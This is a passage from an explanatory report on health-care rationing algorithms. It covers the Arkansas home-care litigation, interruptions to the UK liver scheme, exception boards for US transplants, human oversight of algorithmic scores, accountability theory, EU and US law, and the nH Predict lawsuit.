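The courts stopped the algorithm in stages. In July 2016, the federal judge refused to block the assessment tool or the programme (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016, Justia). In his November judgment, also on Justia, he found that the state had given Jacobs inadequate notice of the change, but rejected her claim about a lack of clear standards. The state rewrote its notices and kept using the algorithm.

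Seven other people then sued in a state court, saying that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from reducing those seven people's hours. On 14 May 2018 he barred it from using the algorithm for anyone. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, explains that he did so because the state had not properly described the new method to the public before adopting it, not because of the coding errors.

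The state then said it had no fallback. Legal Aid argued that nurses could decide again, as they had before 2016. But according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote that his agency, which paid about 70% of the cost, had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve nurses' discretion. Legal Aid replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that the state's letter to the official had been slanted. The queue grew while they argued. The table combines the newspaper's figures with one set from the Associated Press (2018).

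| Date in 2018 | New applicants waiting | People overdue for their annual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| 25 June | over 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 31 August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| 8 October | almost 2,400 | over 2,800 |

The halt protected people already on the programme from new cuts by the algorithm, but new applicants could not get any hours of care. These applicants had not been part of the lawsuit, and some may have needed care more urgently than the people the halt protected.

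Within days, the state tried to bring the algorithm back by passing an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, a finding the state's Supreme Court overturned five to two in 2019. The department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Because the ban was about notice, the state could meet its terms without showing that the algorithm now allotted the right hours of care.

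In January 2019 the state switched to a different algorithm. According to Counsel Stack's *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a nurse employed by Optum asks the questions, and the new algorithm uses the answers to sort people into tiers. Optum also made the care-management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, says the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. If that is right, some people were worse off under the replacement than under the algorithm the court had stopped.

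A court can also rule against a system without ending the dispute. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disability care, and around 2011 some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the families, told a US Senate committee that a federal court had found the system unconstitutional, but that the case was still going on more than seven years later.

### Two interruptions in the UK

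The UK's liver scheme has had two much shorter interruptions, which NHS Blood and Transplant describes in its 90-month review. When the organisation introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, "an unexpected and untested change" also entered the liver scheme, altering how many people on the ordinary waiting list appeared in the ranking for each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later. It did not need to design a fallback because the previous version still worked.

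COVID-19, rather than a fault, caused the second interruption. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, transplant centres could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient, not only the one the scheme would have selected. Surgeons carried out 140 non-emergency adult transplants in those 15 weeks, compared with about 195 in an average period of that length, based on the review's totals. The pandemic could explain the whole difference, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the centres chose.

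This fallback probably disadvantaged people with unusual conditions. While centres were choosing among urgent patients, the lottery that reserves livers for patients with variant syndromes was not running. In the next wave of the pandemic, centres suspended their non-urgent patients in January 2021. Most centres put those with chronic liver disease or cancer back on the list on 6 April, but patients with variant syndromes had to wait until late April. The extra delay was short, but it shows how a group can lose its protection when the algorithm that provides that protection is switched off.

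### An algorithm that Australia kept running

In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, which pays for care that helps older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant, then two algorithms set the applicant's funding level and priority. The eight main levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The government removed assessors' power to change the level, against expert advice.

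The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a critical report on 26 October 2026. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman also found that the trials the government had cited tested earlier versions of the system.

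Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the watchdog called for an independent review and a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. Ministers promised a review, to be released in the first half of 2027, and left the system running in the meantime.

One can argue against halting the algorithm completely. The Ombudsman did not test whether its decisions were clinically accurate, so nobody knows how much a halt would help. More than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help in June, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, and a halt that stopped new assessments, as happened in Arkansas, would lengthen the queue. But trained assessors already interview every applicant, so Australia has a partial fallback that Arkansas said it lacked. Making assessors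 wait for the review before they can correct obvious mistakes is hard to justify.

### Four ways to stop a faulty version

Suppose patients with the rare disease would gain 6 years each, but a new version of the hospital's algorithm estimates 4.4 and gives them no slots. The previous version gave both groups slots at equal rates. As before, doctors assigning slots by hand leave one in ten unused.

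| Response | Common disease treated | Rare disease treated | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the new version running | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Halt it for everyone and match by hand | 81 | 9 | 459 |
| Halt it for the rare disease only, with ten slots set aside | 90 | 9 | 504 |
| Return to the previous version | 90 | 10 | 510 |

A full halt has the lowest total, even though the new version is wrong about every patient with the rare disease. A full halt makes sense when the fault could affect anyone, or when there is no earlier version to trust. Halting the algorithm for one group does better here, but only because the hospital knows which group the fault affects and sets slots aside for those patients.

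If an update introduced the fault, restoring the previous version is usually the best first step, though that version may have other faults. Restoring it doesn't help if the fault was there from the start, as with the UK liver score's handling of cancer.

The fourth option is to catch the fault before the new version decides anything. The hospital runs the new version in the background while the old one continues to allocate the slots, then compares the two lists. In this example, staff would notice in the first round that the new version had chosen nobody with the rare disease. The American lung score's problem with type O blood would probably have shown up the same way, because the live software made a check that the simulation had left out.

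Running a new version unseen while the old one still decides shows whom the new version would choose, but not how all of those people would have done with treatment, because those chosen only by the new version don't get a slot. There may also be no candidates with a rare disease during the trial. If the new version is better, delaying its use loses life-years. In this example, a corrected version would gain 520 life-years, so each round in which the old one still decides would lose ten.

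### What to settle before launch

Those in charge should decide before launch which results will make them stop or roll back the system, because after launch they may have reasons to explain a bad result away. Lecher reports that when Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed against their cuts had given up the right to contest them. Those people could not have known that the software was wrong.

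The simplest reason to halt the system is a wrong calculation. The hospital can keep a set of invented patients, including some with each rare condition it treats, and work out by hand what the algorithm should do with them. It should then run these patients through the software after every change, including changes to connected systems. A single unexplained mismatch justifies going back to the previous version. This test suits rare conditions well because it doesn't depend on the number of real patients. However, it can't reveal mistaken medical assumptions in the formula, because the hand calculation would repeat them.

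A fall in a group's treatment rate can be a second trigger. If 20 patients each have a 50% chance of a slot, five or fewer will get one by luck in about 2% of rounds, so a hospital might act when the number falls to five. But if it watched 1,000 groups of that size, it would get about 20 false alarms every round. Such an alarm should therefore lead to a quick review of the cases or a return to the previous version, not a full halt, which would lose 49 life-years a round. Treatment rates are unreliable for much smaller groups, so a specialist should look at each refusal instead.

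The fallback needs as much preparation as the algorithm. Whoever pays for the treatment should approve the fallback in advance, which might have spared Arkansas months of argument. Staff have to be able to use it at short notice, even in the middle of the night when allocating organs. If the algorithm reserves a share for people with unusual conditions, the fallback should do the same. It should also cover new applicants, who are easy to forget because they have no existing care to lose.

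A gradual launch limits the damage from faults that nobody has yet found. Fries says he advises governments introducing one of his systems to let people keep their existing care, or at least to adjust it slowly, and that Arkansas ignored him. This works for home care, where the state can pay for both the old and new allocations for a while, but not for organs, since a liver can't go to both the patient chosen under the old rule and the one chosen under the new rule.

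The conditions for restarting should match the reason for stopping. If a coding error stopped the system, those in charge should show that the system now gives the right results for the invented patients, and should find and reassess the real patients the error affected. They should also set a date to review the fallback, so that it doesn't become permanent without anyone checking whom it leaves out.

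## Can exceptions and appeals put individual decisions right?

Halting an algorithm affects everyone it ranks, but sometimes only one patient's result looks wrong. Sarah Meredith, the young liver patient in the *Financial Times* investigation, has cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues retell her story, she found out by accident that the UK's liver score existed, and her liver doctors barely knew how it worked. No doctor could override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually came across a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw for herself how biased the score was.

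### What a specialist can add

Case-by-case correction suits rare conditions because a doctor who has treated a disease may know things that a model has too few records to learn. Suppose the algorithm in the 100-slot example estimates that each of the 20 patients with the rare disease would gain 4 life-years, so none of them gets a slot. A specialist can tell that five of them have a form of the disease that responds well and would gain 7 years, while the other 15 would gain only 3. If the hospital makes exceptions for those five, the total rises from 500 life-years to 510. Each exception for one of the other 15 loses two life-years, so five mistakes would cancel the benefit.

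Exceptions work less well when the system's estimates are right and its objective puts patients with rare conditions at a disadvantage, because each exception then lowers the total benefit. Granting them may still be fair, but the panel is then changing the objective one patient at a time, instead of openly and for everyone with a similar claim.

An appeal can be an attempt to get a patient onto the waiting list, raise their priority once they are on it, or change who gets a particular organ. A health system may allow one of these and not the others. Doctors' main power over a particular organ is to refuse it, except for the livers that UK centres allocate themselves.

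### The UK panel that decides who can join the list

Since 2011, a National Appeals Panel has considered people who need a liver but don't meet the usual criteria for joining the UK list. NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Liver Transplantation* (2021) sets out the panel's rules. Any clinician at a designated transplant centre may apply. Each of the seven centres has one vote, but the applicant's centre can't vote, so an appeal needs the support of four of the other six.

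The panel can admit a patient who meets two conditions. The patient must have a better than even chance of being alive, with an acceptable quality of life, five years after a transplant. They must also either face a risk of more than 9% of dying from liver disease within a year or have an unacceptable quality of life that a transplant would correct. Nobody can appeal against the panel's decision, which it aims to make within five working days in ordinary cases. When a patient may die within days, centres have 12 hours to respond.

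Doctors made 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, about 15 a year. The panel approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and doctors withdrew the other two. The panel approved 93% of the most urgent adult appeals, 80% of the other adult appeals and all ten for children. Twelve of the 19 declined appeals were for people with cancer.

Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 had a transplant. Of those, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% of patients nationally who had a first, non-emergency transplant. The panel's patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, which may explain some of the difference. But the results don't suggest that the panel wasted livers on people too ill to benefit.

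The panel decides only whether patients can join the list, and the ordinary allocation rules then determine their priority. Of the 23 adults who won their appeals but had no transplant, ten came off the list because their condition had worsened and two died waiting. One successful appeal was for someone with cystic fibrosis whose liver disease was too mild to qualify under the UK's older severity score. Winning an appeal like that would not have raised Meredith's Transplant Benefit Score.

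The 2021 policy let doctors request extra priority for a few patients. They could ask the other children's centres to prioritise a child who was getting worse, or ask the heads of the national liver advisory group to prioritise someone whose chronic liver disease had suddenly become liver failure. If they agreed, staff registered the patient as having hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer that already had priority, and entered the real diagnosis second. But the policy had no such route for an adult whose score understated an unusual genetic disease. The 2025 draft reforms would create one, through exception points and appeals.

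### How American patients get a higher score

In the United States, a transplant programme can request an exception score if it believes a patient's MELD score understates the urgency of their case, according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) updates related to transplant oncology*. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) lists nine diagnoses for which a computer automatically approves requests that meet written criteria. One of them is cystic fibrosis, so an American patient like Meredith might have had extra priority without anyone having to argue for it.

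The exception replaces the patient's calculated score. The exception score used to rise automatically the longer the patient waited, but since 2019 policy has set it relative to the median MELD score of recent liver recipients in the area (Foutz, 2022, *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*). If that median is 28 and the patient's exception is three points below it, the patient competes with a score of 25, even if their blood tests give 12. The programme has to renew the exception every 90 days.

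Exception requests that don't meet the standard criteria go to the National Liver Review Board, which has separate groups of reviewers for children, for adults with liver cancer and for adults with any other diagnosis. Five randomly chosen reviewers vote, and four have to agree. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020) allow the transplant programme to appeal to the same five reviewers, then to a separate appeals team and finally to the national liver committee. Patients themselves can't appeal. In the board's first two years under the present system for distributing livers, half of all requests, including automatic ones, got an answer in under four days.

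The lung board handles disagreement among reviewers differently from the liver board. *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (Swanner, 2022) describes a design in which nine reviewers have five days to vote. A majority decides, and the patient gets the exception if the vote is tied or nobody votes. The lung committee did not want patients to suffer because reviewers were slow or divided. If every reviewer voted and each independently had a 75% chance of supporting a request, it would succeed 63% of the time under the liver board's voting rule and 95% of the time under the lung board's.

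A lung programme can request exceptions for expected survival with or without a transplant, for hard-to-match biology, and for the points that go to children and past donors. It can't request one for placement efficiency, because those points depend on where the donor is. So a patient who loses efficiency points under the stricter distance scale introduced in 2026 can't recover them through an exception.

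*National Liver Review Board Enhancements Monitoring* (Howell and Schumacher, 2025) gives recent results for several liver conditions. The table also includes UPMC's figure for liver cancers that did not qualify for automatic approval.

| Requests | Period | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure in the lungs caused by liver disease (first requests) | 2021–24 | 95% |
| Liver cancer, not automatically approved (first requests) | 2022–24 | 84% |
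| Children, all diagnoses | 2021–24 | 74% |
| Polycystic liver disease, liver only (first requests) | 2021–24 | 64% |
| Sclerosing cholangitis | 2021–24 | 58% |

The condition at the top has written criteria, and the computer approved 91% of first requests for it without a vote. The two at the bottom have only guidance, which reviewers interpret. For sclerosing cholangitis, which includes the PSC that the UK score handles poorly, the guidance recommends approving patients who have been in hospital for serious infection at least twice in the past year. American patients can therefore get credit for a symptom that the UK score leaves out, but about four in ten of their requests fail.

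A low approval rate may reflect weak requests rather than overly strict reviewers. In the liver cancer cases, the patients the board refused had more and larger tumours on average and higher levels of a protein linked to aggressive cancer. Scott Biggins, who chairs the national liver committee and co-wrote the analysis of these cases, takes this as evidence that reviewers are treating complex cases appropriately.

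Reviews of very rare diseases are harder to trust, because the five reviewers may never have treated one. Specialists in children's lung transplants raised this problem when they asked for their own review board. The lung committee replied that programmes had made just one request for a child under 12 in two years, and that only one or two experts might be free to review each case. A disease with too few patients for a good statistical model may therefore also have too few experts for a panel.

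### Have the boards been too generous?

For years, critics complained that exceptions gave some American patients too much priority. *Fair is fair* describes how median liver scores rose steadily as exceptions spread, and how people with liver cancer exceptions had better results than other patients. A study of almost 79,000 patients found that exceptions were most common where livers were least scarce. In their last two years, regional boards approved 90% of the requests they reviewed. A single national board replaced them in May 2019, partly to reduce regional differences, as OPTN (2017) had proposed.

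We can use Foutz's report to check whether patients with exceptions are in as much danger as others with the same score. The table shows how many people died or became too ill for a transplant per 100 patient-years of waiting, from February 2020 to February 2022.

| Score | Liver cancer exception | Other exception | No exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–28 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| 29–32 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 121.4 |
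| All patients | 17.3 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

At scores of 15 to 28, patients with and without exceptions faced almost equal risks, so exceptions there seem to have been about right. But at scores of 29 to 32, patients without an exception were at least six times as likely to die or become too ill as patients with one. Exceptions at that level look far too generous, though fewer patients had them than before.

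Patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer also got livers faster, at 105 transplants per 100 patient-years compared with 71 for patients without any exception. The difference used to be larger. *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* (Foutz, Noreen and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the national board helped more of the sickest patients without exceptions get livers. However, the pandemic and a new method of distributing livers by distance began at about the same time as the board.

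Stricter review may have hurt some people with unusual conditions. The share of adult liver transplants that went to patients with non-cancer exceptions fell from 12.3% to 4.2%. Part of that fall is only a change in how requests were classified, because programmes had previously filed many cancer requests under "other". The national board refused the first requests of 437 patients, some of whom had cancer. These patients died or became too ill for a transplant at a rate of 20 per 100 patient-years, slightly above the rates for patients with exceptions, and received only 38 transplants per 100 patient-years. The numbers are too small to show that the board chose badly, but there is no sign that the patients it refused were in less danger.

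Regional differences have narrowed but not disappeared. Before the national board, non-cancer exceptions accounted for 11% to 23% of liver transplants, depending on the region. Afterwards the range was 4% to 8%, so the highest region still had twice the share of the lowest.

Exceptions are granted more readily in the heart system, but their use is more uneven. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,369 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and May 2025. Hospitals requested exceptions for 11,508 of them, and regional boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Some hospitals requested exceptions for none of their patients and others for all of them. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain all of that variation.

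Heart transplant candidates get extra priority as soon as their hospital requests an exception, and a board reviews the request afterwards. More than a quarter of the patients with exceptions had a transplant before the board received the paperwork. The board later refused the requests of 174 of them. If those 174 had kept their ordinary priority, hospitals could have offered 163 of the hearts to 11,374 other candidates, 1.4% of whom died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Each heart can go to only one person, so at most 163 of these candidates lost a transplant. Some of them probably needed it more than the patients who received the hearts.

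Exceptions grant priority immediately because someone with a failing heart may not survive a long review. But the UK panel's 12-hour deadline suggests that reviewers can decide urgent cases before the transplant. It is also unclear how much lower the risk is for heart patients with exceptions. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* notes that some studies found clearly lower death rates among them, while others found only that their risk was no higher.

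### When people check an algorithm's advice

A doctor who requests an exception already suspects that the score is wrong. Noticing a wrong score in routine work is harder, and people do it best when they have other information about the case. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child-protection service whose software had sometimes displayed wrong risk scores. Staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

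Doctors often do worse when they receive wrong advice along with the case. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Without help, the clinicians judged the causes correctly 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on hardly helped, since their accuracy was still 9 points lower than without any advice.

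Training doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnostic advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was all correct.

None of these studies involved choosing between patients for a scarce treatment. The closest real case is the American care-management programme, where doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Reviewers probably defer to the model most often when they don't know the disease, which is also when the model has the fewest records. A hospital could ask reviewers for their own estimate before showing them the score, and tell them how many similar patients the score is based on.

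Overrides can also add bias. Ahn and colleagues found no significant difference in race or age between heart patients whose requests the boards approved and those refused at least once. That is mildly reassuring about the boards, but the comparison doesn't cover patients whose doctors never made a request.

### Who wins an appeal, and who loses

Appeals favour patients whose doctors know how to argue for them. Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, found that nearly all refused requests for children had asked for too many points or given too little information. A child could lose priority because of how a doctor filled in a form. Persistence also helps. When an American liver programme submitted a new request after a refusal, instead of appealing, it succeeded 56% of the time. Wealthier patients have a further advantage because people who can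 afford to relocate can register at more than one hospital, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* points out.

Written criteria reduce this advantage, because an automatic exception doesn't depend on how well anyone argues. For other cases, the board could provide a form that asks for everything reviewers need, and staff who help small programmes to complete it. Patients should also be able to ask for a review when their own hospital won't request one. (Whether they have a legal right to one is a question of accountability.)

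Each successful request also moves other patients down the list. They have no advocate in the process and never learn that they were moved. An exception can still be justified, because the original ranking may have put the wrong person first. But reviewers should compare the patient with others who already have the requested score, not just ask whether the patient is very ill, since most people waiting for an organ are.

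If doctors repeatedly need exceptions for the same condition, the score itself probably needs changing, because patients whose doctors don't ask will keep losing out. The UK panel has repeatedly approved appeals for acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disease, and for certain other metabolic conditions, which is a good reason to add them to the ordinary criteria for joining the list. In the United States, the share of renewals approved by computer rose from 26% to 69% between the two periods in Foutz's report. In August 2025 the national liver committee discussed making more liver cancer exceptions automatic (OPTN, 2025).

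Designers can write a rule without hundreds of cases. American programmes made only seven first requests in two years for familial amyloid polyneuropathy, an inherited disease in which a protein made mostly by the liver damages the nerves. The disease still has standard criteria, because doctors understand how it progresses and how a liver transplant affects it. A board that records the reason for each exception and what happened to the patient could write criteria for other rare diseases after a handful of requests.

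## Who is accountable for an automated allocation?

Suppose the hospital with 100 treatment slots turns down Grace, who has the rare disease. Treatment would give her 6 more years of life, but the algorithm estimates 4.4 because the hospital has records of only five earlier patients like her. The slot goes to someone with the common disease who would gain 5. At least five groups of people made a choice that contributed to her refusal:

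| Choice | Who made it | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise life-years | The hospital's board | With a correct estimate, this aim would have given Grace a slot |
| Rely on five records | The hospital's data staff | Few people have the disease |
| Pull small groups' estimates towards the average | The vendor's engineers | The method makes smaller errors across all groups |
| Buy the software after seeing one accuracy figure | The hospital's managers | The vendor offered no figures for rare diseases |
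| Sign the refusal | Grace's doctor | The doctor had no authority to change the ranking |

All five defences are true, and none of these people set out to refuse Grace. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the stronger argument that some machines that learn cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. He called this a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Nobody writes the rules that a learning machine ends up using, so its makers can't foresee everything it will do.

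This argument has limited force in Grace's case. The engineers could not have predicted that she would be refused, but anyone who understood their method could have predicted that it would underestimate some patients with rare diseases. Most rationing algorithms are also fixed formulas, so people can work out their effects in advance. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap appears only if people let it, because they can decide beforehand who will answer for what a machine does.

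The hospital's board is the obvious candidate because it sets the objective. It chose to let software rank patients, and it can demand tests, change the objective or switch the system off. If the board had no reason to doubt the estimate, it may not deserve blame, but it can still owe Grace an explanation and a new assessment, and have a duty to get the software corrected.

That duty is of little use if the board can't find out what went wrong. Becker points out that American allocation tools fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration can't regulate them as devices. She adds that vendors don't have to tell hospitals how they developed a tool. The purchase contract should therefore give the hospital access to that information.

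Without a clear rule, blame tends to fall on whoever signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Of the people in the table, Grace has met only her doctor, who had the least power, except perhaps for the data staff.

### What a fair process requires

Even when it is clear who must answer, people may disagree about what a good answer is. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed the best-known account in the 1990s while studying how American insurers decided which treatments to cover. They observed that reasonable people disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients, and that no principle everyone accepts can settle the question. They therefore asked what kind of process would make a decision acceptable even to those who lose by it. Their theory,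 "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

- The organisation makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- People can challenge a decision, and the organisation revises it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Someone enforces the other three conditions.

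Publicity requires more than releasing an algorithm's formula. Patients also need a plain account of what raises a score and what the score leaves out. Sarah Meredith found out about the UK's liver score by accident, and staff told her she wouldn't understand it.

The demand for relevant reasons applies to each input, weight and target variable. Most people would accept expected survival as a reason for giving someone a liver. It is much harder to defend using past spending to measure how ill someone is, or ignoring everything after five years because the designers had no later data.

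Appeals need someone with the power to change a patient's score, and there needs to be a way to revise the formula when appeals reveal a pattern. An outside body also needs the power to enforce changes, not just recommend them. The Arkansas court could stop the state's home-care algorithm, while Australia's Ombudsman could only recommend changes to the one for aged care.

The main criticism of the theory is that a fair procedure can still produce an unfair result. The hospital with 100 slots could publish its aim of maximising life-years, explain that each slot should do as much good as possible, hear every appeal and submit to an independent regulator. If patients with the rare disease really would gain only 4 years each, all 20 would still go untreated.

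Daniels and Sabin can fairly reply that their process makes a decision legitimate, which is different from proving it just. But this leaves the 20 patients with little protection. An appeal works well against an error, because Grace's specialist can show that her estimate is too low. It is much less effective against the objective, because the panel will judge the appeal by that same objective. If people with common diseases make up most of the committee, they may sincerely regard "the most life-years" as a reason everyone should accept. Preventing that outcome requires limits on what a committee may decide, such as a minimum share or a law.

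### European law

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare.

Developers of a high-risk system must use training data that adequately represent the people it will affect. They must also design the system to keep logs automatically and to let a person oversee and override it. Organisations that use the system to make decisions about people must tell those people that they do. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

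The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

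Even then, the Act may not cover some rationing algorithms. A transplant ranking orders people who are already eligible, so it doesn't clearly fit the wording about eligibility. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which could include a simple points formula. The UK has left the EU, so the Act does not govern how NHS Blood and Transplant ranks liver patients.

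The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The article allows exceptions for explicit consent, certain contracts and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

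A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The same could be true of a score that determines who is offered an organ first. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

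### American law

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but several health and civil rights rules apply to allocation algorithms. The most direct is a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Under this rule, health organisations that receive federal money may not use "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In explaining the rule, the government said that these tools include ones for allocating resources. Since May 2025, the organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

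A rule like this is hard for patients to enforce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care*, Hoffman and Podgurski (2020) argued that biased medical algorithms can violate civil rights law, but people who sue face many hurdles. Algorithms seldom discriminate on purpose, so the natural claim is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private individuals have been unable to bring such claims under Title VI, the main federal law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive public money. In April 2025, a presidential order also told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

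Disability law limits how an algorithm may value a life. Under another 2024 rule, health organisations that receive federal money may not refuse treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not limit someone's access to care by using a measure that discounts extra years of life because of disability. Carla, the liver patient in the earlier example, lost her place to Ben because a second illness meant that each of her years after a transplant counted as 0.6. If that illness is a disability, an American hospital could not use this calculation to rank her. Without the discount, she would come first, with 8 years gained to his 5.

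Since 2010, Congress has also barred Medicare, the public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what it covers, so Medicare could not copy NICE's limits. But the ban doesn't stop a transplant network from ranking patients by years of life gained, provided it counts everyone's years equally.

Many people get their Medicare benefits through private plans, called Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and to have a suitable health professional review any refusal on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told plans that year that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end care based on the prediction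 alone.

None of these European or American laws protects people because their disease is rare. Many rare diseases count as disabilities, but so do many common ones. Carla has a good argument under American law because the calculation gave her years of life a lower value. Grace's argument is weaker because the algorithm underestimated her for lack of records, and the patient who got the slot may well be disabled too. The EU's requirement for representative data comes closest to helping her, though no developer can collect thousands of records of a disease that few people have.

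### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company over a tool called nH Predict.

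The tool compares a patient with similar past patients in a database of about six million. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its predictions, which include how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and whether they may need to return to hospital. Someone with a rare disease will have few close matches in any database, so these predictions are likely to be least reliable for them.

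The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. The plaintiffs say patients who won an appeal soon received another refusal, and the company paid the few claims that got far enough to produce a final ruling. They say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because patients won more than 90% of appeals.

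Press reports often mistakenly call this a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and we can't infer which from the appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, a company that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to check a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

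UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge, and that only its physicians, about 122 of them, can refuse coverage on medical grounds. It says they do so without relying on the tool. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. However, the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and that they send doubtful cases to a physician. The prediction could therefore influence whose care came up for refusal, and when, even if a physician made every refusal. The plaintiffs' side also has evidence of pressure to follow the tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

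In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had said in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, so the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process because their allegations, if true, would mean that appealing was futile.

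The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and the court may never rule on whether the predictions were accurate or fair. An insurer that had promised nothing about doctors' role in the decisions might not have faced these claims.

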